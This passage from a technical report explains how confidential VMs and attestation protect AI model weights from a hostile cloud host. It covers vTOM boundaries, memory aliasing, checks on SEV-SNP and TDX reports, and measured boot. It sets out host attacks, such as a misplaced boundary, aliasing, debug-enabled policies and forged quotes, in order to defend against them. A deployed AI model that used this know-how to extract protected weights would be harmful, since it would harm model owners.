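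The documentation for Linux 6.19 is more cautious, stating that OpenHCL's services can keep their message buffers private but that none yet supports private memory for data transferred outside those buffers. Kisel also dropped two patches that would have turned off bounce buffering for storage, after they were judged architecturally unsound in a discussion. If a device cannot handle encrypted memory, the paravisor puts the data in unencrypted pages that the host's operating system has no mapping for. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this makes theft much harder but not impossible. A verifier should count these pages as shared, because the hypervisor controls the mappings and the model owner doesn't trust it.

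### A 70-billion-parameter model in a vTOM guest

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so its weights take 140 GB. It runs in a VM with 200 GB of memory and a boundary at 2^46 bytes, about 70,369 GB. For simplicity, the processor runs the model without a GPU.

The VM also needs room for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text already processed so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. If the model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 two-byte numbers, one token (a word or part of a word) takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. The first 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. A 40 GB cache then holds about 122,000 tokens across all users. The cache comes from the users' prompts, so it is as sensitive as the prompts.

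| Contents | Size | Place in the VM's memory | Address the guest uses | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravisor, operating system, programs | 16 GB | 0–16 GB | The same | Private |
| Weights | 140 GB | 16–156 GB | The same | Private |
| Key-value cache | 40 GB | 156–196 GB | The same | Private |
| Network and disk buffers | 1 GB | 196–197 GB | 70,565–70,566 GB | Shared |
| Free memory | 3 GB | 197–200 GB | The same | Private |

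When the program reads a weight at 50 GB, the address is below the boundary, so the processor uses the VM's key. When the network driver sends an answer, it writes the answer to an address above 70,565 GB, where the host can read it. A well-designed server encrypts the answer for the user before the driver writes it there.

Suppose someone sets the boundary to 100 GB. The weights between 100 and 156 GB (56 GB, or 28 billion parameters) are then on the shared side, along with the whole key-value cache. A hostile host can put its own pages behind those addresses, and the guest's writes succeed because the addresses count as shared. The host can read 40% of the model and every user's cached context. The kernel might not detect this, because its page tables look as they should.

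Setting the vTOM boundary too low is more dangerous than switching vTOM off, because the VM may keep working. Without vTOM, the processor would treat every data access as shared, since the guest leaves all its C-bits at 0. The kernel could then no longer properly read its starting data, which are on private pages, so the VM would probably crash before it received any weights.

A loader that decrypts the weights into a shared buffer leaks them even if the boundary is correct. The guest must also use the right address range for each device. It uses shared addresses for a device that the host emulates, but it must use private addresses for the TPM because the paravisor emulates it inside the VM. Linux has a special check for this. A kernel that got it wrong would probably send its TPM requests to the host instead of the paravisor.

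### Reserved and excluded ranges on Intel machines

Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. At boot, the machine's firmware reserves a range of physical memory for enclaves, called the Processor Reserved Memory Range. On platforms that combine SGX with Intel's multi-key encryption, Intel gives this range its own private KeyID, separate from those for trust domains. The hardware sets up the key when SGX is enabled. All enclaves share this range and its key, so the processor separates them with access checks rather than different keys.

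The SGX range covers physical memory addresses and applies to the whole machine, and a program must put its secrets inside it. The vTOM boundary applies to the guest addresses of one VM, and everything below it is private by default. To hold all the weights of the example model at once, an SGX machine would need more than 140 GB of reserved memory. An operator who reserves too little must restart the machine to reserve more.

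Intel's Total Memory Encryption encrypts all memory under KeyID 0 by default, but the firmware may exclude one address range (Intel, 2026). One register holds the range's base address and another holds a mask. An address is in the range if it matches the base in every bit that the mask selects. For example, if the base is 2 GiB and the mask selects bit 30 and every higher address bit, the range runs from 2 GiB up to 3 GiB.

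Intel intends the exclusion mainly for memory that the operating system cannot use, but the architecture does not restrict it to that purpose. The exclusion applies only to accesses with KeyID 0. Trust domains use other KeyIDs for their private pages, so an exclusion range cannot expose weights stored on those pages. It matters to the owner of the weights only when they are in an ordinary VM or program and the owner relies on whole-memory encryption to protect them from someone who removes the memory chips.

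A verifier that relies on encryption under KeyID 0 must check the bypass bit as well as the excluded address range. The register that activates memory encryption has an enable bit (bit 1) and a bypass bit (bit 31). If an operator sets both, the encryption hardware is on but everything under KeyID 0 goes to memory as plaintext. Intel allows this because it can make memory access faster. A monitoring tool that reads only the enable bit would wrongly report that the machine encrypts its memory.

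Activating encryption also locks the exclusion registers until the processor resets. Intel's specification is inconsistent about whether the processor ignores later writes to these registers or raises a fault, but the range doesn't change in either case.

### Two addresses for one location

Checks on physical addresses can fail when two addresses map to the same memory location, a problem called aliasing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a badly configured server maps physical addresses 10 GB and 74 GB to the same memory cells. The confidential VM owns the page at 10 GB, and the host owns the page at 74 GB. When the host writes to its own page, the RMP allows the write because the entry for that address lists the host as owner, but the write also changes the VM's memory.

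The host may be able to save the VM's ciphertext and put it back later, which is the kind of replay that SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent. The host does not get the plaintext, because the data are still encrypted with the VM's key.

Large servers make such aliases possible because they spread neighbouring addresses across several memory channels, controllers and processor sockets to increase bandwidth. Before a machine turns on confidential computing, Intel's platform firmware checks for aliases across a set of known-good memory configurations. It also ensures that the configuration is locked, because otherwise an attacker could create an alias after the check passes.

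AMD lists its firmware's AliasCheck feature as containing the mitigation for CVE-2024-21944, the vulnerability behind the BadRAM attack. The feature bit shows only that the firmware supports the check. A verifier needs evidence that the firmware ran the check on the machine being attested and found no aliases.

KeyIDs create another kind of alias. Two Intel addresses that differ only in their KeyID refer to the same memory location, but the processor's caches originally treated them as separate, so they could hold two different versions of the same data. For ordinary multi-key encryption, Intel tells developers to avoid mapping one location with several KeyIDs, or at least to write through only one of them.

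A hostile host would not follow this advice, so TDX needs hardware that enforces it. When TDX is active, the caches hold only one such alias at a time. Intel acknowledges that an attacker can use this mechanism to watch which individual 64-byte lines of memory a trust domain uses. The attacker does not see the data, but a program whose memory accesses depend on a secret could still reveal something about the secret.

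KeyIDs can also cause mistakes in other registers, which use the same combination of base and mask to assign a caching method to a range of memory. If the mask includes the KeyID bits, the setting applies to only one KeyID, and the processor may treat the same memory differently when software uses another. Intel therefore tells firmware developers to leave those bits out of the mask.

### Checks for a boundary set by address

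The checks below apply mainly to vTOM, with SGX's reserved range where it differs.

1. **The launch measurement covers the mode and the boundary.** The initial VMSA is part of what the host loads and AMD's firmware measures at launch, so changing bit 1 of SEV_FEATURES or the value of VIRTUAL_TOM changes the digest. The digest does not reveal either value, so the verifier has to compute the one it expects from a known VMSA and known software. This calculation leaves no room for small errors: Kelley once left a zero out of the boundary in a code comment, which turned 64 TiB into 4 TiB. If the paravisor creates the guest kernel's VMSA after launch, the digest does not contain that VMSA at all, and the verifier has to find the boundary in the paravisor's code.

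2. **All secrets are on the private side.** The boundary must be above the VM's highest memory address, including any memory that the host might add later. As with page tags, a reviewer must also trace the plaintext, here looking for weights, keys or cache entries that go to an address above the boundary. For SGX, the reviewer has to confirm that the program never copies them out of the enclave in plaintext.

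3. **The boundary is locked and memory has no aliases.** Hyper-V fixes the choice of paravisor mode when it creates the VM, and the host cannot edit the VMSA afterwards because it is in the guest's protected memory. Software at privilege level 0 may still be able to change the boundary for the kernel, so the verifier has to include that software in its review. On the physical machine, the verifier depends on firmware to find aliases and lock the configuration. It should require a firmware version that does both.

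4. **The measurement covers the software that can convert pages.** On Hyper-V, this means the paravisor as well as the kernel and its drivers. A tool inside the guest is not a reliable way to find out which mode is in use. The paravisor hides the processor's SEV-SNP and TDX flags from Linux, so a program that looks for them could conclude that an SEV-SNP guest is an ordinary VM. Hyper-V provides its own register describing the mode, but its value is unsigned, so it does not help a remote verifier.

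The table compares the two designs from the verifier's side.

| | Page by page | By address range |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary | The guest's kernel and drivers, through the C-bit or shared bit | For vTOM, the software that prepares the VMSA; for SGX, the machine's firmware |
| When it can change | Whenever the guest converts a page | The host cannot move the vTOM boundary after launch, but the guest can still convert pages; SGX's range changes only after a restart |
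| What the report shows | The type of confidential VM and a measurement of its initial contents, but no page tags | For vTOM, the same, with the boundary included in the measurement if the initial VMSA sets it; for SGX, a measurement of the enclave |
| What the verifier must infer from measured code | Which pages the guest shares, and whether it handles validation errors correctly | For vTOM, whether the paravisor sets and keeps the right boundary, and which pages the guest shares; for SGX, which data leave the enclave |
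| Typical failure | A driver shares a buffer that later receives plaintext | A boundary set too low exposes a large block of memory, or an alias gives the host a second way in |

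## Checking the processor's attestation report

A processor's attestation report reaches the verifier through the host, so the verifier checks the signature before it relies on any field. It then checks the firmware versions, because faulty firmware could have put false values in the other fields.

### Appraising an SEV-SNP report

Software in an SEV-SNP guest gets a report by sending AMD's secure processor a request that includes 64 bytes the software chooses. The request passes through the host, but the host can't read it or alter it undetected because the guest and the secure processor encrypt their messages with shared keys. The secure processor put these keys in the guest's private memory at launch.

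AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines the fields of version 3 of the report. It is 1,184 bytes long, and the signature covers the first 672. A Go library for verifiers on pkg.go.dev accepts versions 2 to 5, so a verifier needs the version number to interpret the rest. It then works through these steps:

1. Build the certificate chain. One of two keys signs the report. The secure processor derives the VCEK (versioned chip endorsement key) from secrets unique to the chip, while AMD derives the VLEK (versioned loaded endorsement key) from a seed that it keeps for one cloud provider. An intermediate AMD key certifies either of them, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. A verifier that skips the chain will accept a report that an attacker wrote from scratch and signed with its own key.
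2. Check AMD's revocation list. Otherwise an attacker who has stolen a signing key can go on using it after AMD has withdrawn the certificate. The list has to be recent, because the host could supply an old one.
3. Verify the signature. Without this check, the host can take a genuine report and replace the measurement. The host can also turn signing off, in which case the signature field contains only zeros. The verifier must treat that as a failure.
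4. Compare the firmware versions with the policy's minimum. An attacker can otherwise use any flaw that AMD has since fixed.
5. Read the guest policy. If bit 19 is set, the host may debug the VM, and it can ask the secure processor to decrypt the VM's pages. If bit 18 is set, the host may attach a migration agent, another VM that helps move this one to a different machine.
6. Check the privilege level of the software that requested the report. If the verifier ignores it, less trusted software in the VM can pass off its own public key as the key of the software at level 0.
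7. Check the platform flags. They show, for example, whether two threads share each processor core, which makes side channels easier to exploit, and whether the firmware has checked for memory aliases.
8. Compare the launch measurement with the reference value. An attacker who gets past this step can run any software in the VM, including a program that sends the weights to the host.
9. Compare HOST_DATA, a 32-byte value that the host sets at launch. Edgeless Systems, which makes software for confidential containers, uses it for the digest of the container policy. In such a deployment, a host that can change the value unnoticed can choose a policy that lets an administrator open a session inside the VM.
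10. Check the 64 bytes of report data for the expected nonce and public key. A host could otherwise replay an old report or present one from another VM.

The choice of key in step 1 affects how much damage a leaked key can do. A provider's VLEK depends on the provider's seed and the firmware version, so the provider's machines at the same version share it. Anyone who extracts it from one machine could forge reports for the others at that version. An owner who wants evidence tied to a single chip should accept only the VCEK and check that the chip named in the certificate matches CHIP_ID in the report.

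When a VM migrates, the secure processor gives the migration agent the VM's context, including the key that encrypts pages swapped out of memory. A host that controls the agent could swap out the pages containing the weights and decrypt them. AMD therefore counts the agent as part of the VM's trusted computing base, and a verifier that permits an agent must also check the agent's own report. For model weights, it is simpler to reject any policy that permits a migration agent, which is indicated by bit 18 being set.

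The host can also request a report about a VM without the guest's involvement. In these reports the privilege level is 0xffffffff and the report data are all zeros, so the host can't use this command to insert its own nonce or key. But a verifier that accepts all-zero report data would have no evidence that the guest took part.

### Which firmware version counts

AMD packs the versions of several components into one 64-bit number, TCB_VERSION. On Milan and Genoa processors, the components are the microcode, the SNP firmware, and the secure processor's operating system and bootloader. Turin processors have a fifth component and a different layout. The verifier uses the processor family and model in the report to choose the layout, then compares each component's version separately.

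Suppose a policy requires microcode 72 and SNP firmware 23, and a machine has microcode 73 and SNP firmware 5. The microcode version occupies the highest bits of the 64-bit version number, so the machine's number is larger than the required one. A verifier that compared the two numbers directly would accept SNP firmware 18 versions too old.

A report contains four of these numbers:

| Field | Firmware version it gives |
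|---|---|
| CURRENT_TCB | The version installed now |
| COMMITTED_TCB | The version that the host has made permanent and cannot roll back past |
| REPORTED_TCB | The version from which the secure processor derived the signing key |
| LAUNCH_TCB | The version installed when the VM started or arrived by migration |

REPORTED_TCB gives the best protection against firmware that misreports its version. The secure processor can derive the VCEK for its current firmware version and for older ones, but not for newer ones. If an attacker compromises old firmware and makes it write false version numbers into a report, the firmware still has to sign the report with a key for an old version. AMD's certificate for that key includes the version, so a verifier that compares the certificate with REPORTED_TCB will detect the false version.

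The host may set REPORTED_TCB below the installed version, for instance to give VM owners time to fetch certificates for the new key. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the host command for this. A low value doesn't prove that the machine is unpatched, but the verifier should still refuse it because an unpatched machine could produce the same value.

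LAUNCH_TCB matters because a host can update the firmware while a VM is running, so a VM might have started on flawed firmware and been attacked before the host installed the fix. Edgeless Systems treats LAUNCH_TCB as the lowest version the VM has ever run with, but AMD's rules appear to allow an exception. A host can install new firmware provisionally, start the VM, and roll back to the old firmware while the VM runs. If the host then reinstalls the new version and commits it, all four TCB fields can show the new version. A model owner who releases the key soon after launch gives the host less time to do this.

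### Policy bits and platform flags

The guest policy and the platform flags overlap, but the policy is the better place to set a requirement. The platform flags describe the machine when the secure processor makes the report. The secure processor enforces the policy for the VM's whole life, and the policy moves with the VM if it migrates. The VM's owner can use the policy to forbid shared cores, require 256-bit memory encryption, or turn off the processor's power meter, which an attacker could use as a side channel.

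The policy can also require ciphertext hiding, a later feature that stops the host from reading the ciphertext of private pages. The alias check has no policy bit, so the verifier has to look for it in the platform flags.

### How AMD computes the launch measurement

The launch measurement is the end of a chain of hashes. The digest starts as 48 zero bytes. For each 4 KB page that the host adds before the VM starts, the secure processor computes

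new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ page digest ‖ length ‖ page type ‖ migration flag ‖ permissions ‖ guest address)

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The input is always 112 bytes long: 48 for the old digest, 48 for the page digest and 16 for everything else. The permissions show what software at each lower privilege level may do with the page.

Including the old digest in the input fixes the order of the pages and prevents the host from leaving one out. The guest address prevents the host from rearranging approved code, and the page type prevents it from presenting one kind of page as another.

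The page digest of an ordinary page is the SHA-384 hash of its contents. The secure processor hashes the initial state of each virtual processor, the VMSA, in the same way, but treats two clock settings as zero. The VMSA includes the address of the first instruction, so a host can't start approved firmware halfway through and skip its security checks without changing the digest.

Some pages enter the chain with zeros in place of a page digest. One type contains only zeros, and another holds the secret keys for messages to the secure processor. A third holds the vetted CPUID answers, so two VMs with different answers can have the same measurement. The host can also add a page as "unmeasured". The measurement then records that the page exists and where it is, but the host can put anything in it. A reviewer must confirm that the firmware never trusts the contents of such a page.

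For example, a 4 MB firmware image takes 1,024 steps to measure. A VM with 8 virtual processors adds 8 steps for their VMSAs, and a VM with 16 adds 16. The same image therefore has a different measurement on each VM, and the verifier needs a reference value for each. The host's choice of page size doesn't change the measurement, because AMD measures a 2 MB page as 512 pages of 4 KB.

Instead of listing every measurement, an owner can sign an identity block containing the expected measurement, the expected policy, and the image's name and version number. The secure processor refuses to complete the launch if the VM's measurement or policy differs from the block's. The report then includes a digest of the owner's public key. The verifier must check this digest before trusting the image name and version number in the report, because a host could supply an identity block signed with its own key.

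A second key, the author key, can certify the key that signed the block. AMD's specification contradicts itself about when the author key's digest in the report is all zeros. According to the table of report fields, this happens when the key is present, but according to the launch procedure, which is almost certainly right, it happens when the key is absent.

### Appraising a TDX quote

On an Intel machine, the evidence goes through an extra stage. The trust domain requests a report from the TDX module, and the processor authenticates it with a secret key that only the processor can use, so the report can be checked only on the same machine. A quoting enclave, a small SGX program outside the trust domain, has the processor check the report and then signs it, producing a quote whose signature a remote party can verify.

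The local check can fail for harmless reasons. If the host updates the microcode or the TDX module between the two stages, the processor's key may change. Intel recommends generating a new report and trying again, perhaps three to five times.

Intel leaves the choice of checks to whoever verifies the quote. For model weights, the verifier needs these:

1. Follow the certificate chain to Intel's root. Intel certifies a key belonging to the platform's provisioning certification enclave, which uses it to certify the quoting enclave's key. The verifier also needs Intel's revocation lists. An attacker could otherwise forge a quote on a computer without TDX, or use a key that Intel has revoked.
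2. Check the quoting enclave's identity. Intel's design allows for quoting enclaves from several providers. An attacker could write one that signs false reports, and its key might still have a genuine certificate chain. The verifier compares the enclave's signer and version with the identity data that Intel publishes.
3. Verify the signature on the quote. If it doesn't, the host can edit any of the fields below.
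4. Find the platform's TCB status. Intel publishes a list of TCB levels for each processor type. The verifier finds the newest level that the platform meets in every component, and reads its status, such as UpToDate, OutOfDate or Revoked. An attacker could otherwise use a published flaw in old microcode.
5. Identify the TDX module. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) lists two measurements for this, one of the module (MRSEAM) and one of its signer (MRSIGNERSEAM). The module manages the secure page tables, so a malicious or flawed one could give the host access to private pages.
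6. Read the trust domain's attributes. If the debug attribute is on, the host can read and change the trust domain's memory and processor state.
7. Check for service trust domains. A service trust domain can read or change some of another trust domain's settings, and the only type that Intel currently supports manages migration. If the verifier overlooks a hostile one, it could help the host move the trust domain's contents elsewhere.
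8. Compare MRTD, the measurement of the trust domain's initial contents. This usually identifies the virtual firmware, and a host that can substitute its own firmware can falsify every later measurement.
9. Compare the four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They cover software that loads after the firmware, so a verifier that ignores them would accept any kernel or inference program that the approved firmware agrees to start.
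10. Check the report data, and any configuration or owner identifiers that the deployment uses. The host sets those identifiers when it creates the trust domain, much like AMD's HOST_DATA.

Step 7 is easy to miss because the host can attach a service trust domain without the guest's approval or knowledge. Only newer versions of the report format include SERVTD_HASH, a hash of any service trust domains the host attached. An owner who doesn't need migration can refuse any trust domain whose attributes allow migration.

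The report has two version fields for the TDX module because a host can update the module without stopping the trust domains. TEE_TCB_SVN and the module's measurement describe the module that created the trust domain, while TEE_TCB_SVN2 describes the one running now. A verifier that checks only the current version could accept a trust domain that started under a flawed module. If it checks only the original version, it relies on Intel's assumption that updates always make the module more secure.

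An attestation service might not let its customers write rules for every field. Policies for Intel's Trust Authority service can check fields such as the TCB status, the debug flag, MRTD and all four runtime registers, but not the report data or the module's own measurement. A model owner who uses the service has to check those two separately.

Newer Intel platforms can use a quoting trust domain instead of the quoting enclave. A separate security engine on the platform certifies the trust domain's key. The verifier still has to follow the certificate chain and identify the software that signed the quote, but the certificates differ between the two designs, so it needs code for both.

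### MRTD and the runtime registers

The TDX module computes MRTD as one continuous SHA-384 hash instead of a chain of separate ones. When the host adds a page, the module feeds the hash a 128-byte record that includes the page's guest address. Separate calls then add the page's contents, with each call hashing 256 bytes and their address. A 4 MB firmware image therefore needs 1,024 calls to add its pages and 16,384 to measure their contents.

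The host can skip the second call for a page that the guest will overwrite. MRTD then covers the page's address but not its contents, as with AMD's unmeasured pages. Unlike AMD's measurement, MRTD does not cover the pages that hold the virtual processors' initial state. The TDX module sets up that state itself, so the verifier relies on its check of the module's identity.

MRTD is final before the trust domain starts. The runtime registers start as 48 zero bytes, and software inside the trust domain updates them as it runs:

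new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ event digest)

Suppose the firmware loads a kernel with digest K and then a command line with digest C. The register goes from 0 to R1 = SHA-384(0 ‖ K), and then to R2 = SHA-384(R1 ‖ C). A malicious kernel can add more events, but it can't remove K or set the register to the value for an approved kernel, because nobody knows how to find an event digest that hashes to a chosen result.

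Malicious firmware could load a bad kernel and record the digest of a good one, so the verifier checks MRTD before the registers.

A register value alone doesn't show which events led to it, so the guest usually supplies an event log as well. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register value. The log needs no signature, because any change to it would produce a different result.

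Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, a guide to the AI developer's encrypted inference service, shows how one operator uses the registers:

| Register | What it covers in Cohere's service |
|---|---|
| RTMR0 | The virtual firmware and its configuration |
| RTMR1 and RTMR2 | The kernel, the initial file system, boot parameters and operating system components |
| RTMR3 | The workload, such as the inference software and its configuration |

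An SEV-SNP report has no runtime registers, and its launch measurement covers only the initial pages, which may not include the kernel. The measured firmware can check the kernel against a hash included in the launch measurement. AMD's attestation guide requires OVMF, a type of virtual firmware, for validating the kernel and its command line. Microsoft's Azure uses a virtual TPM instead.

### When the paravisor requests the report

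A TPM has platform configuration registers (PCRs), which follow the same update rule as Intel's runtime registers. The TPM can sign their values together with a nonce. In a VM with a paravisor, the guest's firmware and kernel record their boot measurements in the virtual TPM that the paravisor provides.

In Cohere's service on Azure, the AMD launch measurement identifies only the paravisor. The report data tie the AMD report to the virtual TPM's keys, and those keys sign the PCRs. The verifier therefore has to follow a longer path:

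1. It appraises the AMD report as before, but compares the launch measurement with reference values for the paravisor.
2. It checks that the software at privilege level 0 requested the report.
3. It checks that the report data match the virtual TPM's public key.
4. It uses that key to verify the TPM's signature and nonce.
5. It compares the PCRs with the reference values for the guest.

If the verifier skips step 3, the host can combine a genuine AMD report with a signature from its own software TPM, which can sign any PCR values the host chooses. Step 2 stops a similar attack from inside the VM. The secure processor lets software request a report only for its own privilege level or a less privileged one. A compromised kernel at level 2 therefore can't get a report marked level 0, so if the verifier checks the level, the kernel can't present its own key as the paravisor's.

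Cohere's policy requires approved values for five PCRs. PCR 4 covers the boot chain and kernel, PCR 5 the disk's partition table, and PCR 11 the operating system image. PCR 8 covers the container policy and guest configuration. PCR 9 covers the initial file system and the kernel's command line, which contains a hash of the main file system. If the verifier did not check PCR 9, an attacker could change the command line to accept a different file system containing different inference software.

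When the report data contains the TPM key, the verifier's nonce goes into the TPM's signature. The paravisor can reuse the AMD report while the key stays the same, so the report may be older than that signature. A new nonce in the TPM's signature therefore doesn't show that the firmware versions in the AMD report are current. On Google Cloud, for example, the secure processor's firmware can be updated at any time.

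The location of the virtual TPM also matters. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a Google-managed virtual TPM that provides evidence about the bootloader and kernel. AMD's report covers the hardware and firmware. An owner who regards Google as the host should accept the virtual TPM's evidence only if AMD's report also covers the TPM's code and key. On TDX machines, Google records measurements of the firmware in MRTD and of the rest of the boot chain in the runtime registers, so the owner can check both without the virtual TPM.

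### Out-of-date firmware

Services disagree about what to do when the firmware is genuine but old. Cohere treats a TDX status of OutOfDate as a warning. It says the status may be acceptable, depending on the security advisories that apply, but recommends a review for sensitive workloads. On AMD machines, Cohere expects the firmware to meet a minimum version in the policy. Phala, which offers confidential cloud computing, is stricter about Intel machines and tells verifiers to check that TEE_TCB_SVN matches the latest version.

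The reasons to warn rather than refuse are mainly practical. A machine can go from UpToDate to OutOfDate without changing, because Intel has published a new list. According to Intel, fixes at the processor level require a restart, so an operator with thousands of machines can't apply them at once. If every verifier refused the old level immediately, the operator's services would stop. The advisory might also concern a feature that the workload doesn't use.

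A verifier has a stronger reason to refuse when the secret is a model, because the owner can't take the weights back once an attacker has copied them, whereas a user who gets a warning can stop sending prompts. A flaw in the microcode, the TDX module or the quoting enclave may also affect the components that produce the quote, in which case the quote's other fields aren't reliable either.

A key broker should therefore refuse platforms with an OutOfDate status by default and allow exceptions only for specific advisories that someone has reviewed, each with an expiry date. Intel Trust Authority policies can use the advisory numbers and the TCB date, so an owner can write such a rule. Phala's check of TEE_TCB_SVN isn't a substitute, because Intel's specification uses that field for the TDX module and the verifier also needs the status of the whole platform.

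### A sample report

Suppose a key broker receives an SEV-SNP report from a VM running without a paravisor on a Genoa machine. The values below are invented. The owner's policy requires at least microcode 72, SNP firmware 22 and bootloader 9, and sets no minimum for the secure processor's operating system.

| Item | Value | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Lead to AMD's root, none revoked | Required | Pass |
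| Signature | Valid, from the VCEK | VCEK only | Pass |
| REPORTED_TCB | 0x481700000000000A | At or above every minimum | Pass |
| COMMITTED_TCB and LAUNCH_TCB | The same | The same | Pass |
| Guest policy | 0xB0000 | No debugging, no migration agent | Fail |
| Privilege level | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Platform flags | 0x25 | Alias check complete | Pass |
| Launch measurement | Equals the reference value | Equality | Pass |
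| HOST_DATA | Digest of the approved container policy | Equality | Pass |
| Report data | Expected nonce and public key | Equality | Pass |

In the reported TCB version, the first byte, 0x48, is microcode version 72, the second, 0x17, is SNP firmware version 23, and the last, 0x0A, is bootloader version 10. All three are high enough. The platform flags, 0x25, have bits 0, 2 and 5 set. Bit 0 means that threads share cores, which this owner accepts. Bit 2 means that the memory uses error-correcting codes, and bit 5 means that the firmware has found no aliased memory addresses.

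The guest policy, 0xB0000, has bits 16, 17 and 19 set. Bit 16 allows shared cores, bit 17 must always be 1, and bit 19 allows debugging. The owner expected 0x30000, which differs only in that bit 19 is not set.

The launch measurement still matches when the policy permits debugging, because the policy isn't part of the hash chain. If the broker compared only the measurement, it would release the key to a VM running the right software. The host could then use the debugging command to decrypt the pages containing the weights.

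The broker refuses to release the key. The operator may have had an innocent reason, such as investigating a crash, but the broker can't tell that from the report. Nobody can change the policy of a running VM, so the operator has to launch a new one with debugging off. If the operator had supplied an identity block signed by the owner, the secure processor would have compared the policy in it with the VM's and refused to complete the launch.

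## Matching measurements to known software and a known model

When a launch measurement equals its reference value, the verifier knows only that two 48-byte hashes match. Nobody can recover the code from its hash, so to know what software the reference value represents, the verifier has to hash a copy of that software or trust someone who has. Prem, which offers confidential AI inference, checks the measurement separately from the manufacturer's signature, because the signature proves only that the evidence came from genuine hardware.

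### From the firmware to the model file

The table follows a measured boot from the first code the VM runs to the model, and shows what a hostile host could do at each step if that step were not measured.

| Link | How its hash can reach the evidence | What the host could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | The processor's launch measurement | Falsify every later hash |
| Kernel | The firmware records its hash or checks it against a measured one | Run a kernel that copies private memory to shared pages |
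| Kernel command line | As for the kernel | Switch off protections or name a different root filesystem |
| Initial disk, a small temporary filesystem | As for the kernel | Run its own program early in the boot |
| Root filesystem | A hash on the measured command line | Replace any program or library |
| Container image | A measured policy that lists approved images | Replace the inference server |
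| Server configuration | The same policy, or a file in the measured filesystem | Turn on detailed logging or load an extra library |
| Model files | A digest in the measured configuration or in a runtime register | Supply a different model |

The Linux feature dm-verity lets one short hash cover a whole root filesystem. The image's builder hashes every 4 KB block, packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes the new blocks, and repeats until one root hash remains. Each block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so a 10 GiB filesystem with 2,621,440 blocks needs 20,480 blocks of hashes, then 160, then 2, then 1. When a program reads a block, the kernel checks it against the tree of hashes, and the read fails if a hash differs. The filesystem must be read-only because any write would change the root hash.

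The VM often downloads the inference server after booting, in a container image that the root hash doesn't cover. Cohere handles this with Kata, which runs containers inside a VM. An agent in the confidential VM enforces a policy that allows only approved images, containers and processes, and the policy is part of the measured configuration.

Deployments differ in how far their measurements extend. Edgeless Systems describes a measured boot for its Continuum platform that extends to the read-only root filesystem, while Cohere's measurements continue to the container policy. Neither description mentions measuring the model's weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for a digest of the model file as part of fetching it, but the attestation evidence in NVIDIA's design covers the guest image and the approved launch configuration.

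### Where the reference values come from

A verifier with the source code can build the image and compare its measurement with the attested one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a typical build into compiling the program, making a container image and packaging it for the TEE. Every step must be reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. A different timestamp in one file changes the hash, and the verifier can't tell from the hash whether the difference is harmless. If the build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using tools such as BinDiff to compare the binary with the source, but an analyst could easily miss a small change.

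WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how small that change could be. Meta built this service to run AI features, such as message summaries, in confidential VMs that its own staff cannot read. When Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reviewed it for the security company Trail of Bits in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Meta compiled the virtual firmware by hand and fetched it from internal storage.

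Hess and colleagues describe how a developer could have replaced the firmware with a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of the kernel hashes instead of all 32. Ordinary tests would still pass. An attacker would need about 4.3 billion attempts to find a malicious initial disk whose hash matched in those 4 bytes, which is feasible on one computer. Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks component versions, but the images were still not fully reproducible at the last fix review.

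A signed manifest takes less work. The software's publisher lists the approved measurements and signs the list, and the verifier checks the signature. Prem's manifests link each release of its VM image to the data that configures the workload. The verifier can tell from the signature who approved an image, but not what the image does.

Manifests also need expiry dates and a way to revoke entries, or an attacker can keep running an old image with a known flaw. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a separate review of WhatsApp's service by the security company NCC Group, lists this problem among its most notable findings. Hess and colleagues also found it but rated it as only informational. For model weights, NCC Group's view seems more appropriate, since a thief needs to run the flawed image only once. Meta now rejects a VM image's proof of approval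 after three weeks.

A dishonest publisher could still sign a special image for one target. A transparency log makes this hard to hide because it is a public list that the publisher can add to but not delete from. Meta submits each measurement to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs a proof that the log contains it. The WhatsApp app refuses to connect without this proof. Hess and colleagues found that the app also accepted proofs from test logs that nobody monitored, and Meta fixed this. The scheme still depends on Cloudflare's honesty.

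Apple uses a similar approach in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. When Apple announced the service in 2024, it promised to publish the measurements of its production software in an append-only log and to release the software images for outside researchers. A user's device is meant to send requests only to servers running software whose measurements are in the log.

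Logs mainly help people detect bad software after it has run. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that tampering either stop the system from working or become publicly discoverable. Under this standard, which Hess and colleagues call "eventual transparency", malicious code may be present as long as someone is likely to find it eventually. That is too late for a model owner whose weights have already been stolen. A key broker should therefore accept only measurements that the owner has approved in advance, and also require that they appear in the log.

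An auditor can also vouch for an image, even one whose source code is secret. A verifier can take reference values from the auditor's statement only if it names the exact measurement and the auditor has checked how the build produced that measurement. An audit of the source code alone isn't enough. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code they reviewed may differ from the code that Meta launched.

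| Source of the value | What the verifier learns | Whom or what it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from source | The image matches source code that anyone with access can read | The compiler and other build tools, and whoever reviewed the code |
| Signed manifest | The publisher approved the image | The publisher, and its control of the signing key |
| Transparency log | The publisher has listed the image publicly | The log's operator, and researchers who inspect the entries |
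| Auditor's statement | An outsider examined this image | The auditor's skill and independence |

Operators can combine these methods. A customer of Cohere's service on AMD machines can check its reference values in four steps:

1. Compare the hash of the policy in the attestation result with the hash of the policy file in Cohere's public repository.
2. Verify the signature on that release and find its entry in Rekor, a public transparency log.
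3. Read the measurements that the release lists for the approved workload.
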